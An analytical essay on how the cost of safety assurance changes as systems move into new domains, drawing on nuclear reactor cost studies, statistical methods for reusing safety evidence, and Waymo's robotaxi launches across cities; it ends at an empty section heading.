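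The yards could count the hours they saved as soon as they launched a ship, but the cracks appeared later, at sea. Assurance has the same problem, but worse. If a reviewer reads half as many pages, the time saved is clear that week, but a dangerous fault they missed may take years to cause an accident. Human drivers, at the average American rate, would have had about two fatal accidents in the driverless miles that Waymo had covered by the end of 2025. Over that many miles, a company's fatal accident rate could double without anyone being able to tell from the deaths alone. Minor crashes would give an earlier warning, but they don't necessarily have the same causes as fatal ones.

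An analyst could check the quality of assurance directly by planting known faults in a system and recording how many each review catches. The analyst could then compare the cost of assurance in the first and tenth domains at the same detection rate.

### Customisation and complexity

Customers often want products tailored to them. Boeing had built over 25 types of 747 by the time it had sold about 1,000 planes, according to Benkard, and airlines customise individual planes as well. Mancini, Locatelli and Sainati (2015), in *The divergence between actual and estimated costs*, point out that local regulations also require changes even to standard nuclear reactor designs, so the nuclear industry has little experience of building identical plants.

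How much customisation raises costs depends on how much experience transfers between variants. Suppose a company validates 40 domains, split equally among four types, with a learning rate of 20% and a first domain that costs 100. If all its experience transfers, the last domain costs about 31. If experience transfers only within each type, the last domain costs 48, because the company has only ten domains of each type to learn from. At Benkard's transfer rate of 70%, the last domain costs 33, so customisation adds little. At 10%, it costs 44. The domains therefore don't need to be identical, as long as most of the work in one is useful in the next.

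Complexity adds a different cost, because an engineer who changes one part of a system has to recheck every part connected to it. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of parts can roughly quadruple the interactions to check. Engineers limit these connections with clean interfaces, but this is harder in a learned driving system, where retraining to handle fog in one city can change how the system behaves in others.

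Complexity can also increase because a technology succeeds. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) describes a hypothesis from the 1980s that wider use of nuclear power inevitably makes it more complex and so more expensive. A country with a few reactors can run them at full power all the time. When reactors supply most of its electricity, their output has to vary with demand, and the country also needs an industry to make and reprocess fuel. A self-driving taxi company faces a similar burden as it expands, because each software release has to work in more cities.

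### The dispute over nuclear costs

Grubler estimates that the cost per kilowatt of French nuclear capacity rose about 3.5-fold after inflation between the first of the country's 58 pressurised water reactors and the last. His figures on construction times for each series show a similar trend. Yet France should have been a good place for reactor builders to learn. It built all 58 in about three decades, and one state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered them in large batches and managed the construction itself. EDF's chief executive, Marcel Boiteux, told engineers to save their improvements for the next series.

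| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Average construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 |

Grubler had no cost records for individual reactors, so he divided the programme's total spending each year among the reactors under construction, using assumptions about how spending rises and falls during a project. Across 24 combinations of data and assumptions, the cost increase ranged from 3-fold to 4.2-fold, so the finding that costs rose overall is fairly secure. But EDF was often building several series at once, and the method cannot separate them, so it could miss a saving within one series if the next series cost more.

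Mancini and colleagues report that workshop speakers from the reactor manufacturer AREVA and the École des Mines, a French engineering school, agreed that French reactor costs had fallen when they compared similar reactors. Using figures from France's national auditor, AREVA calculated that costs fell by 2% to 26% between the first and last reactor of each series, with an average of 16%. The largest fall, in the 18-reactor CP1 series, equals about 7% for each doubling of the number of reactors built, well below the rates for aircraft and memory chips. The École des Mines research, by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, found that a company's second reactor cost 12% less on average than the first of its kind.

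Both sides can be right. If costs fell by 16% within each series and still rose 3.5-fold overall, each new series must have started about 50% above the final cost of the previous one. EDF's builders saved money as they repeated a design, but each redesign added far more than they had saved. The 50% is only a rough estimate because the two sets of figures come from different sources.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* addresses whether France was typical. It summarises a 2016 paper by Lovering and colleagues, who collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. Two of the researchers worked at the institute, which wants to make nuclear power cheaper. The United States, where costs had risen steeply, was an outlier. Several countries had much milder increases, and South Korea's costs fell continuously.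 South Korea had imported large foreign reactors before developing its own design, and a single company designed, built and ran them all. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

Other researchers objected to the use of overnight cost, which is what a reactor would cost if its builders could finish it in a single night. It leaves out the interest that builds up during a long project. According to *Better late than never, but never late is better* (Portugal-Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018), Koomey and colleagues and Gilbert and colleagues both argued that this hides the financial cost of delays. Measuring assurance only by reviewers' hours would similarly leave out the cost of a fleet that sits in a depot for six months awaiting a permit.

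Portugal-Pereira and colleagues then extended the data to China and other newer nuclear countries. They found that recent reactors had an average overnight cost 60% higher than early ones, and that three quarters of the latest generation had run significantly late. Both studies measured overnight cost, so interest cannot explain their different conclusions. Some of the difference may arise because Portugal-Pereira and colleagues excluded demonstration plants, which Lovering and colleagues had included, and averaged across countries. They also found that the trend varies by country and attributed this to national policies and regulation, which fits South Korea's record quite well.

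The evidence that costs do not always rise is stronger than the evidence for any single explanation of why they change. Even when costs fall substantially, the cause can be hard to identify. The reactor at Taishan in China took 60% fewer engineering hours than the first reactor of the same design, at Olkiluoto in Finland. Mancini and colleagues say that nobody has established whether this came from repeating the design or from building it in China. Similarly, if a company's second city takes less work than its first but is also in an easier jurisdiction, it will be hard to tell whether experience or the jurisdiction reduced the work.

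### Stricter rules or poor productivity?

Safety standards can rise with experience, because operators discover problems that nobody had predicted and regulators respond. Aviation authorities have raised standards after accidents. The cost of assurance can then stay flat even as the people doing it get faster. Suppose the cost of meeting each requirement falls by 20% with every doubling of the number of domains, and the number of requirements doubles between the first domain and the eighth. By the eighth domain, each requirement costs 51% as much, but there are twice as many, so the total is 102% of the original despite the learning. The spending on added requirements may be worth it if it improves safety.

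Researchers disagree about how much of the increase in reactor costs came from stricter standards. Grubler accepts that later French reactors were safer but thinks this explains little of the rise. He mainly blames larger reactors, the replacement of American components and designs with French ones, and the entirely new N4 design.

Oversight plays a bigger role in the American evidence. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Eash-Gates and colleagues, who traced 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings. The underlying records attribute most of the increase to "meeting accountability type requirements", a category that includes regulatory reviews, inspection, equipment qualification and testing. This may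 be the closest these studies come to a long-run record of assurance costs, and it shows them rising. But the category also includes ordinary project control, so it overstates the cost of assurance alone.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that labour productivity on American nuclear sites had fallen continuously, and by more than in American construction as a whole. This decline is hard to separate from the effects of regulation, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeatedly ordered design changes to half-built plants during the 1970s and 1980s. A crew that had to tear out finished work would look unproductive in the records, even if it worked quickly. But builders also caused delays, and in recent Western projects they started construction before finishing the detailed design.

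Forsyth and colleagues used a model to estimate how much each party contributed to the extra cost. They compared two official cost estimates for the same 1,144-megawatt reactor in 1987. One was for a well-run project costing $1.46 billion and taking 72 months, and the other was for a typical project costing $2.53 billion and taking 98 months. Including interest, the gap was $1.31 billion. In the model, design and management account for 40.6% of the gap, construction subcontractors for 26.1%, the regulator for 22.2% and equipment suppliers for 11.2%.

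The regulator's share depends heavily on an assumption. Forsyth and colleagues estimated how much rework came from poor engineering and poor construction, then attributed the rest to incomplete designs and assigned it to the regulator. That step accounts for about 17 of the regulator's 22 percentage points. They also took their figure for low productivity from the recent Vogtle project in Georgia. Both estimates are for 1987, so the model explains why some plants cost more than others at that time, but cannot show how much standards had added since the 1970s. It does make a good case that management can matter more than regulation when everyone faces the same rules.

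A new rule probably also adds more to costs the later it arrives. Builders can meet a new requirement by changing some drawings if it arrives before construction starts, but they have to demolish concrete if it arrives halfway through. Similarly, a robotaxi company could meet a new evidence requirement much more cheaply before it starts its supervised miles in a city than after it has driven them all.

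Some American firms did learn while the industry's costs rose. Forsyth and colleagues review a study by Komanoff, which found that costs fell by 7% with each doubling of the number of plants an engineering firm had built. Another study they review, by the US Energy Information Administration, found that builders became cheaper with experience, but the effect was statistically significant only where the utility acted as its own builder. Outside contractors may have learned too but kept the savings. Similarly, outside assessors hired by a hospital or car company could need fewer hours for each new domain but charge the same fee.

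## How much old safety evidence counts in a new domain?

A company entering its tenth city already has safety records from nine others. The more those records count, the less new testing the tenth city needs. Statisticians have developed several ways to give old evidence partial weight. In most of them, the length of the old record matters less than how well the assessor understands the differences between the old cities and the new one.

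### Starting from nothing

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in any given mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. An assessor who wants 95% confidence asks for enough miles that a car no safer than the target would have only a 5% chance of completing them cleanly. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

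n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Put the other way round, after n clean miles the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. That is more than Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by the end of 2025. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

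Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths during the test. A car twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement over human drivers would require 11 billion miles.

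Aviation researchers met the same obstacle earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that better statistics could not solve the problem, because there is too little evidence. They added that a program's reliability varies with where people use it, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one environment well enough to predict reliability in another.

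### Counting minor crashes instead

Less serious accidents happen much more often, so they give answers sooner. The table shows Kalra and Paddock's results for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
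| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A company can drive this many miles in a single city. Waymo drove 2.7 million supervised miles in San Francisco in 2021. If its cars had had no crashes, that would have been enough to show that their crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers, but too few miles to show the same for injuries.

Soon after the RAND report appeared, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested using crashes as the main measure. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) pointed out that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from being fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. If crashes remain as survivable as they are now, a low crash rate implies a low death rate.

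A driverless car's crashes may be less survivable than a human driver's. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A driverless car that crashed half as often would cause twice as many deaths if each crash were four times as likely to kill. This could happen if the car avoided nearly every parking scrape but occasionally failed to see a lorry across a fast road. A few million miles of driving would clearly show the drop in crashes but provide almost no evidence about the death rate.

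The number of deaths per crash also varies between domains. A company moving from city streets to motorways can expect more deaths per crash, because speeds are higher. Crash data from the old domain therefore support a claim about deaths in the new one only if the two domains have similar kinds of crashes.

### Giving old miles partial credit

Suppose an assessor counts each old mile as a fraction w of a new one. If the old miles were free of deaths, the new domain needs

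n(new) = 275 million − w × n(old)

A company with 200 million clean old miles would need another 275 million if those old miles were given a weight of w = 0, 175 million at w = 0.5 and 95 million at w = 0.9. These weights are invented, so the figures are only illustrative. But the choice of weight needs a justification, because an assessor who chose 0.9 instead of 0.5 would reduce the required testing by 80 million miles.

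Current practice tends either to reject old evidence or to count it in full. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this may be too strict, since small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. California's rule for driverless lorries counts comparable miles driven elsewhere in full, up to a limit.

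An assessor can justify a weight in between if the two places differ only in how often the same conditions occur. Salako and colleagues write a system's failure probability as a sum over types of situation,

failure probability = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …

where t is how often each type occurs and q is the probability that the system fails in it. If every q is the same in both places, the failure rate can rise by no more than the largest increase in any t. The cautious weight is therefore the smallest value of t(old)/t(new) across all types.

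Suppose it rains during 5% of miles in the old city and 30% in the new one. The weight is 5/30, or one sixth, so 200 million old miles count as 33 million and the company needs to drive another 242 million in the new city. The weight is low because only 10 million of the old miles were in rain, and the car's remaining faults might all show up only in rain. If the new city has snow and the old one had none, the whole record's weight is zero, and the company has to test in snow separately.

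This calculation fails if the same condition is more dangerous in the new place, as rain would be if the streets were steeper. It also requires detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes logs that engineers can divide by place, light, road surface, speed and software version. The paper also analyses records that show a safety monitor failed but omit whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real hazard. Assessors using such records could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to be cautious. A company that wants to reuse its evidence in later cities therefore has to decide what to record when it starts in the first one.

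### Why more old miles stop helping

A fixed weight has the serious flaw that, if w is above zero, enough old miles will remove the need for any new ones. At w = 0.1, 2.75 billion clean miles in one city would be enough to call the car safe in every other city assigned that weight, without any local testing.

A hierarchical model treats each domain's failure rate as a random draw from a common distribution. Records from old domains help estimate that distribution, but even unlimited records from them cannot show where in it the new domain's rate lies. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that nuclear engineers have used such models to assess new safety systems from the records of similar ones.

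Suppose a company has driven so far in so many cities that it knows the distribution exactly, and that its cars cause deaths at half the human rate in the average city. How many clean miles it needs in the next city depends on how much the rate varies between cities. (The figures below assume a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative.)

| Spread between cities | Cities where the car is worse than human drivers | Clean miles needed in the next city |
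|---|---|---|
| Low (standard deviation a quarter of the average) | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | None |
| High (standard deviation equal to the average) | About 1 in 7 | 91 million |

With the high spread, the old record counts as 183 million miles, and another billion old miles would add nothing. The company would have to drive 91 million clean miles in each later city, a third of what it would need with no old evidence. The testing needed per city would fall sharply after the early cities and then level off, as in the learning curve with a floor. The company could lower the floor by making the car safer everywhere or by making its performance more consistent between cities.

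Real companies have to estimate the distribution from a handful of domains, so the number of domains matters as well as the miles. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for a related problem, how far to trust a development method that has always worked. After n successes in n attempts, someone who began with no idea of the success rate should put the chance of another success at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

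If we apply this to cities, four successes give an 83% chance that the fifth will also meet the standard, and 18 successes give a 95% chance for the next one. The formula doesn't include the miles driven in each city, although the company needs many miles to know that each city was a success.

An assessor who knows the failure rate in each old city can do better by using the differences between them. The next table shows how far below the target the typical old rate must be for the assessor to be 95% confident that a new city will meet the target, with no miles driven there. It uses the standard formula for predicting one more observation and assumes the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. The rate in a city one standard deviation from the middle differs from the typical rate by a factor of 1.5 when the spread is low and 3 when it is high.

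| Old cities | Low spread | High spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 times | 4,900 times |
| 3 | 3.9 times | 41 times |
| 5 | 2.6 times | 13 times |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 8.3 times |
| 20 | 2.1 times | 7.0 times |
| Unlimited | 1.9 times | 6.1 times |

The third, fourth and fifth cities are very valuable as evidence and those after the tenth add little, but only if the new city is a fair draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Five dry, flat cities with wide streets will show similar failure rates, however different the sixth is. A company that begins with easy cities will therefore underestimate both the average failure rate and how much it varies between cities. A varied set of early cities would provide better evidence than more miles in similar ones.

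Littlewood and colleagues have two objections to hierarchical models. The assessor has to specify a probability distribution over all the possible distributions of failure rates, and few people could justify their choice. The old and new systems must also be similar enough to group together, which is hard to show for software. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends asking experts to estimate the effect of the change directly, and warns that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs everything the assessor can learn from the old data.

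### Reasoning from the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to specify a prior, a distribution that gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, and then updates it with the results. When tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". Of all the priors that fit those statements, it uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

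Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the RAND problem. Let p be the human death rate, ε the much lower rate that the engineers aim for, and θ the assessor's confidence before road testing that they have achieved it. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt sits just above p, because a car barely worse than the target is the hardest to tell from a good one. For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, their result gives

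n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

If ε is a hundredth of p, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simulation, from verifying simple backup systems, or from how similar systems performed after passing the same checks. This confidence is harder to justify for a learned system, for the reasons given in the first section.

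The car then moved from city A, where it had driven 69 million clean miles, to city B. The assessor had some confidence that city B was no more dangerous for the car.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the required testing. At 80% confidence, city B needs more testing than city A did, despite the record from A. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the car had met its engineering goal in city A, but has only the weaker comparison for city B. An assessor who could justify 90% confidence for B directly would again need just 69 million miles.

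Additional miles in A help little. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, at 80% confidence that the car is no worse in B, B would need about 195 million miles of testing with no old record, and about 160 million with the most useful possible one, which is roughly 360 million miles long. As the old record grows beyond that length, B needs slightly more testing, which they call the "too good to be true" case. An extremely long clean record suggests that the car is almost perfect in A, so to be no worse in B it would have to be almost perfect there too, and the 20% doubt about that has a larger effect on the amount of testing needed.

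At 99% confidence, the old record is much more useful. About 93 million clean miles in A would remove the need for any in B. A company might therefore save more by studying how the two cities differ than by driving more miles in A, provided the study can support 99% confidence.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the method to test scenarios instead of miles. In their example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Dangerous scenarios make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, which they use to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% initial confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season. The goal is to gain confidence that its summer failure rate is below one in 1,000.

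After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as another 120 summer scenarios would. Each winter scenario is worth about 0.12 of a summer one on average, and the benefit levels off as more are added. The numbers are invented, and the step from a lower share of dangerous scenarios to exactly 90% confidence is a judgement. This is still a better way to choose a weight than picking one directly, because the assessor has to state what the two domains have in common.

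The method helps least when a company moves to a harder domain, because it relies on the claim that the new domain is no more dangerous than the old one. That claim fits a move from winter to summer, but rarely one from Phoenix to a snowy city. An assessor could instead claim that the new city is at most twice as dangerous, but would then need a better safety record from the old city to reach the same conclusion.

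Littlewood and colleagues proved that treating a new domain as if it were the old one can be too optimistic, even when the new domain is certain to be easier. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car has a fault that causes a failure on one trip in ten in the old city, and that a car without the fault never fails. In the new city, the same fault would cause a failure on only one trip in 1,000. After 100 clean trips there, an assessor using the old city's failure rate would put the chance of a fault at about three in a million. The correct figure is 9%, because a car with the fault would probably also complete 100 trips in the new city without failing.

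A safety case that counts successes from earlier domains must also count the failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that, after fixing a fault, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes and to assume that the fix changed nothing. A team might instead restart the test and ignore all earlier results, wrongly believing this to be the cautious choice. A robotaxi company makes the same mistake if it leaves an accident in its third city out of the safety case for its fourth because it has since updated the software.

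All these calculations also assume a constant failure rate, and the basic versions assume that test results are independent of each other. Thousands of trips down the same street are less informative than the same number spread across a city. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to tests that may be related. A researcher behind the driverless-car work conceded in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on prior confidence.

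### Entering a domain in stages

A company can start carrying passengers before it has evidence for a lifetime of service. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* explains how this works for aircraft. Makers can test a new type of plane for about 100,000 hours, while the whole fleet may fly a billion hours over its lifetime. But only a few planes fly in the first six months, so the tests need to support a prediction only for that period. If nothing goes wrong, those flights support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six months.

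If each stage multiplies the total experience by ten, four stages raise it from 100,000 hours to a billion. The calculation requires at least 90% initial confidence that the software has no faults. Salako and Muhammad describe a version for driverless vehicles called confidence bootstrapping, in which the size of each deployment depends on a conservative prediction from the safe driving so far.

Starting with a small fleet could make a new city much cheaper to enter, because paying passengers would cover some of the cost of collecting evidence. However, the company would still have to collect that evidence, and the public would bear part of the risk while it did. Counting only the miles driven before launch would make assurance seem cheaper when much of it had moved to after launch.

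### Bounds on error under distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers have approached the problem from another direction, by asking how much worse a model can perform when its inputs change. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, they proved that

error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + D + λ

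D measures how different the inputs are in the two domains. Any two models of the kind under consideration may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest combined error across the two domains that a single model of that kind could achieve. It is large if the same input has different right answers in the two domains, because no single model could then do well in both.

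Suppose software misreads 5% of scans at the hospital where its developers tested it, and a second hospital buys it. If D is 10% and λ is 2%, the software will misread at most 17% of scans at the second hospital. The real error rate could be anywhere below that, but this limit might be enough to show that the second hospital should run its own tests.

The developers can estimate D from unlabelled scans, which are easy to collect. To measure λ, they need correct diagnoses for scans from the new hospital, and producing those is a large part of the local validation they hoped to avoid. They usually assume instead that λ is small. That assumption would fail if doctors at the new hospital defined a disease differently, even if the scans looked exactly the same.

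For rare failures the bound is almost useless, because it adds D, the difference between domains, to the error rate in the old domain. If we treat each mile as one decision, a D of one in a million would by itself allow a death rate about 90 times that of human drivers. Developers also could not measure a difference that small. The usual guarantee on an estimate of D improves only with the square root of the number of samples, so an accuracy of one in 100 million would take around 10 quadrillion samples.

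The weight from the rain example works better for rare failures because it multiplies the old failure rate instead of adding to it. A sixfold increase in rain can raise a tiny failure rate at most sixfold. But to use the weight, engineers have to know every condition that matters and how often each one occurs in both places, and they have to show that the car handles each condition equally well in both. Much of that work is local hazard analysis, so a company that wants to drive fewer test miles in a new city has to spend more on understanding the city.

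## Do driverless vehicles need less validation in each new city?

Waymo offered public rides in five American cities at the end of 2025 and in fifteen by mid-September 2026. It has also opened its newer cities faster than its older ones, so a new city probably takes less validation than it used to. The drop is hard to measure because Waymo announces dates and crash rates but not what each city cost.

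### What Waymo does in a new city

In a new city, Waymo's staff first drive the streets themselves, as they began to do in Sacramento in February 2026, according to the company's *From the road* (2026). The system then drives with a specialist behind the wheel, and engineers compare its performance with an established baseline to find out what is unusual about the city. Waymo told GovTech that test drives in San Diego could help the software recognise emergency vehicles, whose behaviour, appearance and sirens vary by region.

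Waymo's engineers adjust the software where needed, check the change in simulation and on the road, and include it in a regular software release. Improvements in how the software handles sirens in San Diego can therefore help in the next city. Waymo reports finding fewer local peculiarities in each new city, possibly for this reason, but gives no count.

The cars then drive without a specialist, carrying only employees at first. Later Waymo invites people from a waiting list, and finally it lets anyone book. Validation continues after the service opens to everyone. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it was still testing driverless trips at one local airport and had not begun them on the city's freeways.

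### How long each city took

The table gives the main dates for ten cities, mostly from Waymo's announcements. The last column shows the number of months between the first drive without a specialist and the day anyone could book a ride. A dash means no date is given.

| City | Tests with a specialist | First driverless operation | First public driverless rides | Open to all | Months from driverless to open |
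|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | Late 2017 | 2019 | October 2020 | About 35 |
| San Francisco | Early 2021 | March 2022 | Late 2022 | June 2024 | 27 |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | February 2023 | 2023 | November 2024 | About 20 |
| Austin | 2023 | March 2024 | 2024 | March 2025 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 2024 | – | June 2025 | June 2025 | – |
| Miami | 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | 5 |
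| Dallas | 2025 | About December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | About 8 |
| Nashville | 2025 | – | 2026 | June 2026 | – |
| San Diego | January 2026 | July or August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | 2 or 3 |
| Denver | 2025 | July or August 2026 | September 2026 | Waiting list in October 2026 | – |

San Francisco and San Diego are useful to compare because the same state agencies regulate both. In San Francisco, Waymo began its main round of supervised testing in early 2021. It gave employees their first driverless rides in March 2022 (Waymo, *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*) and opened the service to everyone in June 2024, about 41 months after that round began. In San Diego, supervised testing began in January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo speeds across America*. The first members of the public rode on 1 September (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open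 to the public*). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone could book, about nine months after supervised testing began.

If San Francisco was Waymo's second city and San Diego roughly its twelfth, the time fell by 44% with each doubling of the number of cities. That rate would match the learning rate for transistors, one of the fastest on record, and is almost certainly too high for validation.

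Most of the time saved came after Waymo had decided that the cars could drive alone. In San Francisco, Waymo drove for 14 months with specialists in the cars and another 27 without them before opening the service. *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026) reported on 8 July that the specialists would leave the San Diego cars in the coming weeks, which means they left in July or August. San Diego therefore had about seven months with specialists and two or three without. The stage with specialists, which is the closest measure of validation, only halved, and its learning rate is about 23%.

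The other 27 months in San Francisco had less to do with testing. Waymo applied for its last Californian permit in December 2022 and got it in August 2023, then kept a waiting list for most of another year. Waiting lists partly reflect a shortage of cars and depots. Axios reported that Waymo invites riders gradually while it adds vehicles and builds up charging, servicing and maintenance.

The start dates are uncertain too. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) mentions a visit to San Diego earlier in 2025, when the company found that its system was adapting easily. The plan for that visit, according to Times of San Diego, was to begin with manual driving and keep specialists behind the wheel throughout. GovTech reported that by late 2025 Waymo had mapped parts of the city's roads and highways and expected to have test cars there within about a week. If we count from the earlier visit, San Diego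 took up to 21 months to open, and the learning rate for the whole process drops from 44% to 23%.

By that count, San Diego's supervised stage, at up to 18 months, was longer than San Francisco's. The comparison would be unfair to San Diego, because the company's cars had also driven in San Francisco years before 2021. Earlier driving also complicates the figure for Austin, where a blind man rode alone in one of Google's driverless cars in 2015, about eight years before Waymo came back to prepare a taxi service. Moving the starting date by a few months can double a nine-month figure but has little effect on a three-year one.

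### Permits, easy cities and small service areas

Waymo was also waiting for permission during San Diego's nine months. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a wider operational design domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, and in January Waymo asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026) reported the approval on 14 August. Waymo took its first public riders 18 days later.

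Engineers may therefore have finished testing well before September. But Denver and Tampa opened to their first riders on the same day, and neither needed California's permission. All three cities may have been ready at about the same time, or Waymo may have delayed some launches so that they would coincide.

The November approval is more informative than the delay. It covered San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state, but Waymo's staff did not start preparatory driving in Sacramento until the following February. For Sacramento, the department must have relied almost entirely on evidence from elsewhere, which makes this one of the clearest recorded cases of evidence from one place being used to approve another. A regional permit also spreads the cost of the state's review over every city in the region.

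Local politics could undo that saving. Axios reported that the board of San Diego's transit agency voted in January to ask the state for local control over whether driverless cars may operate, and sent letters of protest to both state agencies. If California agreed, Waymo might have to seek permission again in every city.

Waymo also chose San Diego partly for its similarity to cities that already had driverless cars, such as Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, a spokesperson told Times of San Diego. A city chosen this way should produce few surprises. Waymo has moved more slowly in Denver, which gets regular snow. It started testing there before its main tests in San Diego and admitted its first riders in both cities on the same day, but Denver still had a waiting list after San Diego had opened to everyone. A single snowy city is weak evidence, but a delay is what we would expect in a harder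 domain.

Cities that count as "open" also differ in how much area the service covers. Waymo's service areas usually start at 20 to 60 square miles. Las Vegas's covered 24 in October 2026, while Phoenix's has grown to about 350. In late October, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five cities in a week, including La Jolla, which had been left out when the San Diego service opened to everyone two weeks earlier. Starting with a small area lets a company launch sooner and do much of the remaining validation afterwards, so part of the apparent saving may be work Waymo has postponed. But the speed of the October expansion suggests that adding streets in a city where Waymo already operates is fairly cheap.

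San Diego, like San Francisco, opened with a new generation of vehicle, but this time the vehicle and its new driving system arrived in several cities at once (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). The same vehicle was also entering service in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. These cities could share the cost of checking it, which would make validation in San Diego look cheaper even if the local work had not changed.

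### Could more staff explain the speed?

San Diego took about a fifth as long as San Francisco, but it would have taken the same amount of labour if Waymo had assigned four and a half times as many people to it. In its announcement for San Diego, Denver and Tampa, Waymo said only that it had spent months validating the system on local streets. It gave no test miles, staff numbers or spending, so nobody outside the company can rule out equal labour for San Diego alone.

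The number of launches makes it much less likely that new cities needed, on average, as much work as the early ones. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in five cities between 2019 and 2025, less than one a year, and in ten more in the first nine months of 2026. If each had needed as much work as the early ones, Waymo would have had to do more than ten times as much launch work a year. The company had about 2,500 employees in 2025. It could afford to hire more, since it raised $16 billion in February 2026, more than all its outside funding up to 2024, and contractors can supply test drivers. But it is hard to believe that Waymo increased its number of experienced safety engineers tenfold within a year or so.

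The work per city has therefore almost certainly fallen. But this argument doesn't show how much the next city will cost, or how much of the fall comes from learning rather than from spreading shared costs, since most of the cost of developing the simulator, the safety case and the driving system fell on the early cities.

### Crash rates by city

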